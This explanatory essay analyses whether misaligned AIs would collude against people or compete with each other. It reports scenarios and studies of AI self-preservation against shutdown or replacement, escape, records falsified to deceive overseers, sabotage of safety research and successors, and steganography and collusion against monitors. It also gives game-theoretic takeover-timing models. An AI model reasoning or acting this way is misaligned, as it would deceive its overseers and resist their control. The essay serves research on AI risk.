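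Current AIs do not have an explicit utility function that could be merged with another AI's. If a model has stable goals, they are spread through the same weights that hold its knowledge, and its behaviour also depends on the text it is working from. Defenders of the idea can reply that future AIs might find the part of their network that ranks outcomes, or that AIs with cleanly separable goals would outcompete others because they could merge. But for some time to come, developers will decide how AIs are built, and they have little reason to make merging easy.

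Reading another network may also be about as hard as reading a brain scan, which can record an enormous amount about a brain without revealing whether its owner will keep a promise. An AI would also have to know that the weights it was shown were the ones running, and companies do not usually let a competitor's AI examine their weights. Two AIs could avoid part of this problem by building a shared successor at a site they both monitor and handing over their resources in small steps. Ruthenis concedes that each might still try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but expects superintelligences to overcome this, since humans sometimes manage to agree on treaties.

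If AIs could reliably verify one another's goals, people with the same tools could probably catch at least some of the misaligned AIs. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and argued that in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. The danger is greatest if AIs learn to read each other long before people can read them. AIs' ability to read each other will probably improve gradually, in which case their first attempts at merging may be clumsy enough for people to notice.

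### Negotiating faster and more often

Ruthenis finds both of these explanations plausible but thinks one can make the case without them. Powerful parties often hate each other and still work together to exploit weaker ones, as oligarchs do in some countries. Ruthenis argues that this happens because they can talk to each other faster and more often than they can talk to anyone weaker. They can use each round of talks to protect their own interests, which leaves anyone absent worse off.

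AIs might be able to communicate especially well. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that they will exchange neural representations directly, so they would not have to reduce a messy concept to a single word. AIs under supervision might also hide messages in ordinary text or code (steganography). Ruthenis doubts that paying another AI to expose these messages would solve the problem, because the first message it decoded might be a convincing argument for turning on the humans.

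The essay illustrates this with a story about colonisation. A member of a pre-industrial tribe meets envoys from two industrial nations that hate each other. He offers to lead one side into a trap if the other will protect his tribe. The offer is tempting, but the envoys meet their rivals several times before they see him again, and they hint at the tribe's hostility to gain an advantage in another dispute. The rivals become suspicious, so the trap is worth less. Once the rivals understand the scheme, they make a counter-offer that the tribe cannot match. In the same way, Ruthenis argues, an offer of two extra paperclips for good work would hardly interest an AI negotiating with other AIs over how to divide the galaxy.

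Colonial history only partly supports this view. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African state taking part. But colonial powers also often fought each other, and they armed local allies to help. France and Britain both had Native American allies in their war for North America in the 1750s. Ethiopia bought rifles from several European countries, including France and Russia, and used them to defeat an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

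One commenter made a similar objection to Ruthenis, describing colonisation as a race between competitors who cooperated very little. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off by playing both sides. The commenter replied that outcomes varied greatly, with the Cherokee faring much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that the choice of ally probably mattered, but did not claim that playing both sides had generally helped. That seems about right. Rivalry between strong powers gave weaker peoples bargaining power, at least while the powers needed them, but it was poor long-term protection.

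Bandwidth also seems to be only part of the explanation. European governments communicated with each other far better than with the peoples they colonised, yet they repeatedly went to war with each other. AIs under supervision might even find it easier to communicate with people than with each other, since people can talk to an AI openly and at length, while two AIs planning a revolt have to negotiate in messages that nobody notices. Ruthenis's argument becomes much stronger once AIs can talk freely.

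### Setting AIs against each other

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan of controlling AIs by making them compete. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths divided into warring factions. The children use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

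Yudkowsky and Soares think the pressure to collude would be strongest if people used misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Success would permanently end those AIs' chances of controlling the future, so the AIs would search hardest for a way to work together just before the work was finished. Adding AI monitors creates another problem, because a monitor has to be clever enough to see through the other AIs' tricks but not clever enough to betray people itself. They also argue that collusion is already technically possible, since AIs trained separately can send each other secret messages.

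Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that collusion is easy for a few similar AIs that can talk freely, but gets harder when the AIs are more numerous and diverse, or when a single defector can ruin the plan. If each of 20 AIs has a 95 percent chance of keeping a plot secret and their choices are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If they always make the same choice, the chance is still 95 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely the AIs' choices are linked. Using models with different training from different developers would probably weaken the link.

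An informer helps only if people believe its report and can still act on it. The children's treasure stops working as an incentive once the sociopaths can seize it, and rewards for AIs would likewise stop working once AIs could overpower everyone else. Before that point, a reward and some protection from retaliation could be worth more to an AI than a share in a risky plot. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much more convincing for superintelligences than for the AIs that would come before them.

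### Would some AIs side with people?

The discussion so far has assumed that every AI is misaligned, but in practice some might care about people to some degree. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay argued that these partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around humanity. The misaligned AIs might then band together, but only out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The commenter expected that the Axis powers would have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis granted that this argument was stronger than the one the essay set out to refute.

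There is also a case that AIs would side with each other against humans. A comment on *Why not wait on AI risk*, a post linking to an essay by Robin Hanson, argues that unless developers solve alignment, AIs will differ from humans in systematic ways, which makes "all the AIs against the humans" the alliance that stands out. Other alliances look unstable. If all but one of the AIs joined the humans to defeat the last one, each winner would have to worry about being next. But the AIs would have the same worry after defeating the humans, unless they could merge or otherwise enforce a deal, and some might prefer to strike a rival first.

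Dai described a different weakness of a human-led coalition in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He pointed out that an AI which lets people shut it down or change it, a property called corrigibility, could not easily merge with an AI that refuses to allow this. Corrigible AIs might therefore lose out to AIs that can merge freely. However, AIs on the human side could coordinate openly and use hardware that people control, though it is unclear whether people could make them promises worth trusting.

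A partly aligned AI could help people even if it joined the AIs opposing them. Suppose P cares mostly about paperclips but gives some weight to human survival. Any successor that fully represents P's goals would also have to give human survival some weight. If Greenblatt is right that AIs would give up little by sparing humans, a small weight might be enough for people to survive, though they would still have lost control.

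## The view that misaligned AIs would be rivals

If P, whose goal is to make paperclips, and S, whose goal is to make staples, defeated humanity together, each would then be the other's main obstacle, and a far more capable one than people were. Unless they can merge their goals or enforce a deal, each is as dangerous to the other as either is to people.

Small differences in goals could be enough to make misaligned AIs rivals. Developers might regard an AI that wants metal paperclips and one that wants plastic paperclips as the same failure, but each AI would get almost nothing it wanted if the other won. New rivals would also keep arriving as companies released new models, which is a problem for the many takeover scenarios in which an AI behaves well for years while it gathers strength.

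### The cost of waiting

A pseudonymous blogger has put this problem into a simple model. Let *P(t)* be the probability that an AI beats humanity if it attacks at time *t*, and let *N(t)* be the effective number of AIs competing for control, including the attacker. The number is "effective" because a weak competitor counts for less than a strong one. If each competitor is equally likely to win the fight that follows, the AI's chance of final success is

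*S(t) = P(t) / N(t)*.

Suppose *P* starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while *N* starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold a year. The table compares this case with one in which the two growth rates are swapped.

| Years waited | Final success if *P* doubles and *N* grows 1.5-fold | Final success if *P* grows 1.5-fold and *N* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
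| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

With the original rates, the AI should wait about 6.6 years, until it is certain to beat humanity, and then attack at once, since further delay only adds rivals. It might prefer a riskier plan that was ready sooner. If a plan had a 50 percent chance of beating humanity after three years, the AI's overall chance of winning would be 0.5 ÷ 1.5³, or about 15 percent.

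With the rates swapped, the AI's chance of winning falls by a quarter every year, so it does best by attacking immediately, even though it will almost certainly lose. The blogger calls this the kamikaze scenario. A starting chance of 10 percent or 0.1 percent would lead to the same conclusion, because only the growth rates matter. The AIs with the most reason to attack early are the ones that improve slowly and expect better AIs to overtake them.

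These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The blogger thinks that taking over the world is very hard and that *N* will probably grow much faster than *P*, but concedes that few people in AI safety would agree. The model is also of little use if one AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within months, because rivals would not have time to appear.

I'd be wary of the division by *N* in any case.

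The model assumes that beating humanity gives an AI no advantage over the other AIs. If the winner could use captured factories and data centres to defeat its rivals, its chance would be closer to *P* than to *P/N*. The model also assumes that an AI gets nothing if it never attacks. An AI that expected to get even 2 percent of what it wants by staying at its job would do worse by attacking with a 1 percent chance of success.

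An AI could also try to slow the arrival of rivals. In one of the blogger's examples, an AI with the swapped growth rates waits three years and then arranges for a competing AI to kill hundreds or thousands of people, which frightens society into building fewer new AIs. This halves the first AI's chance of beating humanity, but *N* then grows 1.2-fold a year instead of twofold. If the AI waits about ten more years, its chance of final success is about 2 percent, twice what it would be if it attacked on the first day. If the slowdown comes after six years instead of three, the AI would have done better to attack at the start.

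### First-strike advantage

Several AIs could instead pool what they know, so that their joint chance of beating humanity grows faster than the number of competitors. But they would have to trust each other while they prepared. The blogger illustrates this difficulty with a payoff table. Its numbers can be read as each AI's percentage chance of gaining control, with A's listed first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
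|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| **A strikes** | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If both AIs wait, they are sure to defeat humanity, and each then has a 50 percent chance of defeating the other. If both strike, there is a 60 percent chance that neither ends up in control. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both strike, and each has a 20 percent chance of control instead of 50 percent.

The result depends on a lone striker getting one percentage point more than it would if both AIs waited. If it got 49 instead of 51, neither AI would gain by attacking one that waits, so mutual waiting would be stable. It would still be fragile, because each AI would have to be confident that the other would wait. Let *q* be the probability that the other AI waits. Waiting is then worth 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) and striking is worth 49*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so waiting is better only if *q* is above 10/11, or about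 91 percent. If a lone striker got 30, waiting would be better if *q* were above one third.

Whether misaligned AIs would attack each other depends heavily on the first-strike advantage, which is what a party gains by attacking before the other does. This advantage would be large if one surprise hack could disable every instance of a rival, and smaller if the rival had copies in many places and could retaliate. If humans are vigilant, an attack on another AI might alert them to both AIs, which would reduce the benefit of attacking and could keep misaligned AIs at peace with each other.

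Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives reasons why even very capable AIs might fail to avoid a war that both would rather avoid. Each AI may have private information about its strength and a reason to hide it. They may also be unable to make binding promises, which matters most when power is shifting. Suppose A would win half the time if it fought B today but only a fifth of the time next year. B could promise to treat A generously next year, but by then it would have little reason to keep its word. A therefore does better by fighting today unless the war would destroy more than 60 percent of what they are fighting over.

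AIs may later solve these problems by inspecting one another or building a joint successor. Clifton thinks the dangerous period could come before that, when AIs can already start destructive conflicts but cannot yet design trustworthy successors. Taking time to build one might also leave an AI far behind its competitors.

Better promises would not prevent every war, either. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, agents have an incentive to commit early, so that others who learn of the commitment have to adapt to it. If P commits to accepting at least 60 percent of the world's resources before it learns that S has done the same, no peaceful division can satisfy both commitments.

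### Old versions against new ones

Some of an AI's most threatening rivals might come from its own developer. Companies fix faults, add training data and adjust which behavior they reward, and any of these can change a model's goals. Suppose one version's goal is to make blue paperclips and its successor's is to make red ones. If the successor takes over, it will make no blue paperclips. The successor will also have better training and probably more of the company's hardware. The older version's one advantage is that it exists first, so it has reason to sabotage the successor's training, escape, or attack before the successor is ready.

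Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes the same predicament, in which a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over can expect its developer to replace it. The AI can still influence the distant future if a later AI takes over and is willing to serve the earlier one's goals. The later AI might be willing because the two happen to share goals, because it chooses to repay the earlier one's help, or because the earlier one secretly shaped its training. Redwood Research doubts that any of these is a reliable option. The AIs are very unlikely to share goals if those goals are self-regarding, they cannot agree on repayment in advance, and an AI secretly training its successor would have to succeed at alignment where its developers had failed.

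Successive versions might not have such different goals. They often share a pre-training run, and a goal about the world that came from it might survive later training. An older version might also value red paperclips almost as much as blue ones, and would then find a successor's victory nearly as good as its own. The conflict is sharpest for AIs that want one exact thing and place no value on anything close to it.

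Experiments suggest that models distinguish between possible successors. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. The company has since promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That might reassure an AI that wants its weights to survive, but not one with goals it can only pursue while running.

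What a model takes itself to be also matters. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to. Different versions learned that they were their weights, a running instance, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The training data contained no wishes or recommended actions. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or reject proposals to end one of these things.

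After the training, models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that identified with their family resisted the end of the model series 27 points more often, but resisted every other change 17 to 35 points less often. Weights-identified models approved proposals to shut down the current deployment 74 percent of the time if an identical deployment would take over, and 18 percent of the time if an unrelated one would. When given control over a successor, models that could see themselves in more than one place tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

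These choices were made in written scenarios, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do with real access to a successor's training. But they suggest that conflict between versions is not inevitable, and that developers could influence it. A model that identified with its whole family would have less reason to fight the next version, but it might also have more reason to help that version deceive people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* also provides some direct evidence against automatic rivalry, reporting that every model tested took misaligned actions to protect another model.

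### Would an AI build its own replacement?

In many takeover stories, an AI improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. Salib (2024) argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply to AIs too. A misaligned AI that built a smarter one would face its own alignment problem, and failing to solve it could keep the first AI from achieving its goals.

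An AI could train a new system on the same objective that its own training used, but the two might still be rivals. Suppose that objective rewards an AI for each paperclip it makes. If the new AI gets credit only for its own paperclips, the old AI has built a stronger competitor for the same steel. They could instead share a single score, but the old AI may not care about the score. Training may have led it to value bending metal, because that was how it earned rewards. A more capable successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The old AI would regard that as a disaster, even though the successor would make more paperclips.

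The old AI may not be able to read its own weights, in which case it could not copy its love of bending into the successor. It could make exact copies of itself, but Salib expects these to be rivals too, because he thinks self-regarding goals are the likely default result of training.

The argument also depends on the order in which AIs gain abilities. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is easiest, improving AI is harder, and aligning the improved AI is hardest. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore recognise the danger before it could improve itself safely. He predicts that, if AIs got what they wanted, progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability. He also suggests that a few such AIs might jointly hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing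 false results.

AI progress has not levelled off since 2024, but this is weak evidence of what AIs want, because companies decide whether to build the next model. It does show the main weakness of the argument as reassurance, which is that people can keep improving AI even if an AI refuses to improve itself.

Competition could also change the AI's own decision. Suppose it expects a 90 percent chance that its company will replace it with a model that has only a 5 percent chance of sharing its goals. If it does nothing, the chance that the AI in its place a year from now shares its goals is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent. If it secretly influences the next model's training, its replacement becomes certain, but the chance that the new model shares its goals rises to 30 percent. Influencing the training is the better choice, even though it will probably fail. Doing nothing would be better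 only if the chance of replacement were below about 74 percent.

Salib accepts that arms races could push AIs into improvements they would rather avoid, though he thinks AIs might be better than people at agreeing to stop. He also accepts that an AI which solved its own alignment problem could improve itself without fear, but argues that if alignment were easy for AIs, people would probably solve it too. But a simple goal might be much easier to pass on than the full range of human values, in which case the AIs with the simplest goals would be the most willing to improve themselves. An AI could also become considerably more powerful through safer steps, such as using faster chips or better tools, before it had to risk changing its goals.

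### A scenario with several superhuman AIs

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) is a story about how such rivalries might play out. It is set in 2027 because the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario was, but its author does not treat that year as a median forecast. Three American companies, OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start within a month of each other, and the Chinese company DeepCent is further behind. NeuroMorph later merges into Elaris, leaving three main AIs.

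| AI | Developer | Whose side it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain | Its own |
| Deep-2 (at first Deep-1) | DeepCent | Its own |
| Elara-3 | Elaris Labs | Mostly that of the United States and its allies |

Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its misalignment, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. Deep-1, which already effectively runs DeepCent, finds the stolen model and secretly allies with it. They combine hundreds of thousands of their instances into one organisation, so that each depends on the other. Meanwhile, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The results confuse the human experts, but the president still orders Agent-4 shut down.

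By then Agent-4 has escaped. It publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons and work with terrorist groups on viruses, but they estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over. Waiting would lower their chances, because Elara-3 has far more computing power and will soon overtake them. The *P/N* model has the same closing window, but with many weak rivals instead of one strong one.

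The two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, try to provoke a world war. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and the United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry but does not escalate further. The two AIs then bargain with Elara-3. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the remaining quarter and Earth on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms treaty and this deal, which they hide from most governments. Enforcing the treaty at first means shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Humanity survives and eventually settles other planets, but the Chinese leadership loses power after its own AI betrays it.

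The misaligned AIs in the scenario never fight each other. AI Futures Project explains that each would have betrayed the other once it could seize power alone, but neither reached that point. Most of the violence is between countries, which the AIs manipulate. The scenario therefore supports a narrower version of the rivalry view, in which an AI betrays the others only once it can seize power without them.

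Under the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75 percent of space, although they have only a 10 percent chance of winning. If the sides had divided space according to their chances of winning, as Scott Alexander suggested for merging AIs, the pair would have got about a tenth. They get more because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. An AI that cares about people can be at a disadvantage when it bargains with AIs that do not.

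The story's author thinks it about as plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

### Would rivalry give people a warning?

The blogger who proposed the *P/N* model draws a hopeful conclusion from it. If AIs are rivals and cannot take over quickly, the years before a takeover should be full of failed attacks, sabotage between versions, and AIs that expose one another to win people's trust. If one AI came close to winning, the others might help people stop it. People who were paying attention would have many chances to respond.

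The risk from repeated attacks depends heavily on whether people respond to the failed ones. If each attack has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50 percent after 69 attacks. But if people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attack's chance of success, the chance that any attack succeeds stays below 2 percent, however many follow.

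A weak AI might also give no warning. Redwood Research imagines a misaligned model called CoCo-Q that knows it will soon be obsolete. It finds security holes in its data centre but sees no plan worth the risk of being caught. CoCo-Q is in much the same position as a kamikaze AI, but it has a better option than a hopeless attack. It sabotages safety research where mistakes are hard to detect, and never attempts a takeover. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which does take over.

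This seems at least as plausible as a series of failed revolts. Two AIs that are both hiding from people would also have reason to keep their conflict secret, and sabotage between them might look like ordinary bugs or criminal hacking. Warnings can also be false, since an AI could cause a real disaster and frame a competitor for it. Even a true warning may not be understood. In the AI Futures scenario, Agent-4 confuses the experts even though Elara-3 is telling the truth. Rivalry probably raises the chance of a warning, but people can't rely on getting one or on understanding it.

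### When AIs fight each other

A war among AIs could kill a great many people even if it were not about people. AIs might attack the power stations, networks and factories that their rivals use, which people also rely on for hospitals, water and food. They might recruit governments and armies, as Agent-4 does. Even a failed first attack in a long struggle could be worse than any war so far if it involved an engineered virus.

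The AIs might not care about most of this damage. Clifton points out that a conflict can be terrible for people without harming the interests of the AIs that fight it. For example, P would mind losing a steelworks but not the town around it. Some AIs might also be unusually willing to fight. If training rewards an AI for scoring higher than its opponents, it can gain by hurting them even if this also hurts it somewhat, and Clifton warns that this could produce something like spite.

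Making AIs better at keeping promises and proving their intentions to one another could prevent some wars between them, though Clifton notes that more credible commitments can also make threats more attractive. If the AIs are misaligned, enough trust to avoid a war with one another could also allow them to plan one against humanity.

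## The view that AIs would be many parties bound by trade and law

Some writers expect AIs to differ in what they want, as people do, and to have ties to particular people and companies. They therefore think a war involving AIs would probably have humans and AIs on both sides, whereas most stories of such a war put every AI on one side and every person on the other. In their view, peace depends less on shared values than on institutions such as courts, markets and police, which already let people who disagree live together.

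Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, set out much of this position in a thread of short posts, *Matthew Barnett's Quick takes*, in April 2024. He doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. He expected misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and spend their pay on whatever they wanted. He compared them to genetically engineered people, who might become much smarter than everyone else and still prefer to work within existing institutions.

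If institutions matter this much, aligning each AI would not be enough to prevent conflict. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes this point about AIs from different developers, which could each serve their own developer faithfully and still fight one another, as armies loyal to different countries do. The essay suggests that developers either make their separate systems compatible or build one joint system.

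People who hold this view can accept that some AIs will eventually coordinate far better than humans. They expect this ability to improve gradually, and they think humans will hand over most control while AIs are only somewhat better at coordinating than people. In that case, a perfectly united bloc of AIs might still confront humans, but only after humans were no longer in charge.

### One dominant AI or many

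Trade and law would protect nobody if one AI got far ahead of all the others, because owners would then keep their property only as long as that AI allowed it. In January 2026, a blogger called this case "AI monotheism" and a world with many AIs of roughly equal power "AI polytheism".

Whether we get one dominant AI or many depends partly on how fast the leading AI can improve itself compared with the size of its lead. Suppose its nearest rival is six months behind, and each round of improvement takes three months and doubles an AI's abilities. The leader will be two rounds ahead and four times as capable, and it will stay four times as capable if the rival improves at the same rate. Weaker AIs can also join forces. A leader of strength 4 would beat any one rival of strength 1 but might lose to six of them together. The blogger leaned towards expecting many AIs but stressed how uncertain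 this was. An AI that could improve without months of retraining, or disable its rivals in one cyberattack, might still end up as the only one.

A world of many AIs gives developers more than one attempt at alignment, and the other AIs might restrain a single misaligned one if defence is about as easy as attack. But competition could gradually push out the AIs that care about people. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. If one reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year, while the other spends some on helping humans and grows 1.8-fold, the first will be about eight times as large after 20 years. Safety work also faces a trade-off, because safeguards that stop a misaligned AI from seizing power would also stop an aligned AI from disarming its misaligned rivals.

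### Growing rich without theft

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) illustrates the economic argument with an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it has no rights, its owner can switch it off or retrain it as soon as it reveals its goal, so it has a strong reason to hide the goal or escape. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. Theft and fraud would then be poor strategies, because the AI could not buy any more paperclips if people caught and deactivated it. Barnett makes an exception for AIs that value stealing for its own sake, but thinks these would be rare.

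AIs might also want property rights as protection from one another. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi, argues that once seizing property becomes normal, everyone has reason to fear being next. People over 80 produce little and could not defend their savings by force, yet younger people don't usually propose taking those savings, partly because they expect to be old one day. AIs become obsolete much faster than people age, so an AI might want a rule that protects owners who can no longer compete.

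It is less clear that honest work would make AIs rich. If a company can cheaply train a competing AI, wages for AI work will fall towards the cost of running the hardware. Assadi's proposal also requires companies to persuade their AIs to hand over enough wages to cover the cost of training and running them.

In the comments on Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI has a reason to evade any rule when breaking it would help. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips than one that cannot, but it might make even more if it could also secretly release a pandemic. Byrnes imagined an AI that could double its wealth by killing certain humans, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it loses everything when caught, the crime leaves it with an average of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its present wealth. The chance of getting caught would have to be above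 50 percent to deter it.

Barnett replied that in the near term a pandemic would cause a recession and severe retaliation from the survivors. That answer is reasonable for the next few years, but it depends on people being able to detect and punish the crime.

Byrnes also argued that human law works because almost everyone cares about fitting in. When only about 1 percent of people are indifferent to norms, the rest will shame and punish them, even if doing so leaves the punishers somewhat worse off. If 99 percent of AIs were indifferent, someone would also have to watch the police and the judges. Barnett thought that people mostly avoid cheating because they rarely gain from it, and that societies adjust their rules when cheating starts to work. His example was students cheating with ChatGPT, which spread because it worked. This example seems to support Byrnes at least as much as Barnett,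 since schools can correct their mistake the following year, but people might not get a second chance with a powerful AI.

### Why wars happen although bargains are cheaper

Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that differing values alone do not lead rational parties to fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would normally prefer some division of those things to fighting. The philosopher Goldstein applies the same theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* but finds it much less reassuring.

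Suppose AIs and humans are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. Let *p* be the AIs' chance of winning a war and *d* the share of the pot that the war would destroy. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AIs and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the humans. If *p* is 50 percent and *d* is 20 percent, each side expects 0.4 from war. Any deal that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AIs think they have a 70 percent chance of winning and the humans think they have a 60 percent chance, the AIs will insist on at least 0.56 and the humans on at least 0.48. These shares add up to 1.04, more than there is to divide. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. Nobody has fought such a war before, test scores do not translate into chances of victory, and each side has reason to bluff. Many people may also be slow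 to believe that they need to bargain with an AI.

The model describes AIs with roughly human-level power. An AI that was almost certain to win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to offer anything. Goldstein compares that case to people stepping on anthills.

### When one side doubles its strength

A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, even if both sides agree about their chances of winning. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. The sides start out equally strong and agree to split the pot evenly. Then the AIs double their strength, so their chance of winning rises to two thirds.

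| | AIs' chance of winning | What war is worth to the AIs | What war is worth to the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the doubling | 67% | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The AIs now expect to gain more from war than the half they agreed to. They can demand a new split, and the humans will do better to accept any share above 0.27 than to fight.

The humans can foresee that the AIs will grow stronger and take more. Suppose there is a new pot each year for six years, the AIs double their strength after the first year, and a war would settle who gets every remaining pot. If the humans fight at once, they expect 0.4 of each pot, or 2.4 in total. If they keep the peace and the AIs later push them down to about 0.27 of each pot, they get 1.33 over the last five years. Even if the AIs gave them the whole pot in the first year, their total would be only 2.33. The humans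 therefore do better to attack immediately, which gives the AIs reason to strike first. An even split for all six years would have given each side 3, but the AIs cannot credibly promise to keep it.

Goldstein argues that this commitment problem would be unusually severe with AIs because they get stronger as developers add chips and data, may gain some abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in power that would have taken years. Slow shifts are easier to manage because the parties can adjust their deal a little at a time, so Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

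Some of the most important agreements would change the parties' bargaining power. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while one that humans allow to improve itself becomes stronger. Compromise is hard in both cases because a small concession makes the next one easier to extract.

Having many AIs might reduce the problem, since the others would also have reason to restrain any AI that was gaining power quickly. But humans would be growing weaker relative to all of them, so people could still have to accept worse terms every year, even with allies among the AIs.

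### Fighting without shared limits

If war broke out, the two sides might find it hard to limit the damage. Goldstein illustrates this with the following payoffs, where side A's are listed first.

| | B limits the war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **A fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does best by holding back if the other does too. With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies often build this confidence without talking, by relying on limits that both can recognise, such as a river, a border, or the line between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points. They work best when they are symmetrical, so that a side that bombs a city can expect one of its own cities to be bombed.

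AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. A biological weapon that kills people would not harm software, and many of the data centres that humans would want to attack are in or near human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry in advance, for instance by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, or by giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. These suggestions are not very convincing. A published list works only if humans can find and destroy the clusters on it, and AIs that can copy themselves elsewhere may not care much about losing one.

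### Contracts and property for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts people and a misaligned AI in a prisoner's dilemma, and they propose a legal remedy. The AI belongs to a company, and if it shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to disable it.

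Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it, and they could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

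Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harms done to them, as corporations can. An AI might sell a cancer treatment in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would have future deals to lose. The threat of fines could then deter AIs from fraud, violence or gathering too much power. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, such as voting, are probably unnecessary.

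In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual peace was worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent 5, being attacked while peaceful 0, and mutual attack 1. If trade adds 4 to mutual peace, peace is worth 7, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side should then keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than one third likely to do so, but should still attack first if it is sure the other will attack. If the gains from trade ever fall below 2, the original dilemma returns. Extensive trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent them from going to war in 1914.

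The proposal therefore depends on humans continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose an AI that can earn $500 an hour designing drugs needs a warehouse inspected. It would do better to pay a person $30 an hour than to do the job itself. This is comparative advantage, and it works well while AI labour is scarce. But if another copy of the AI could do the inspection for $2 an hour, nobody would pay a person more than $2, which is not enough to live on.

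In the comments on a post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the paper's authors replied by citing "cost disease", the tendency of spending to shift towards work that machines have not made cheaper. That might keep some human services valuable for a long time, but only those that buyers specifically want from a human.

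The proposal is also in some tension with Goldstein's own account of war. Contracts that compensate AIs with computing power would make them stronger, and a fast shift in power is one of the most likely causes of a fight. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might use their contracts to gain power, but think the incentives for peace would usually outweigh the danger. Their view is more plausible if the law limits how much computing power an AI can accumulate and people can still enforce the limit.

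### A law that leaves humans out

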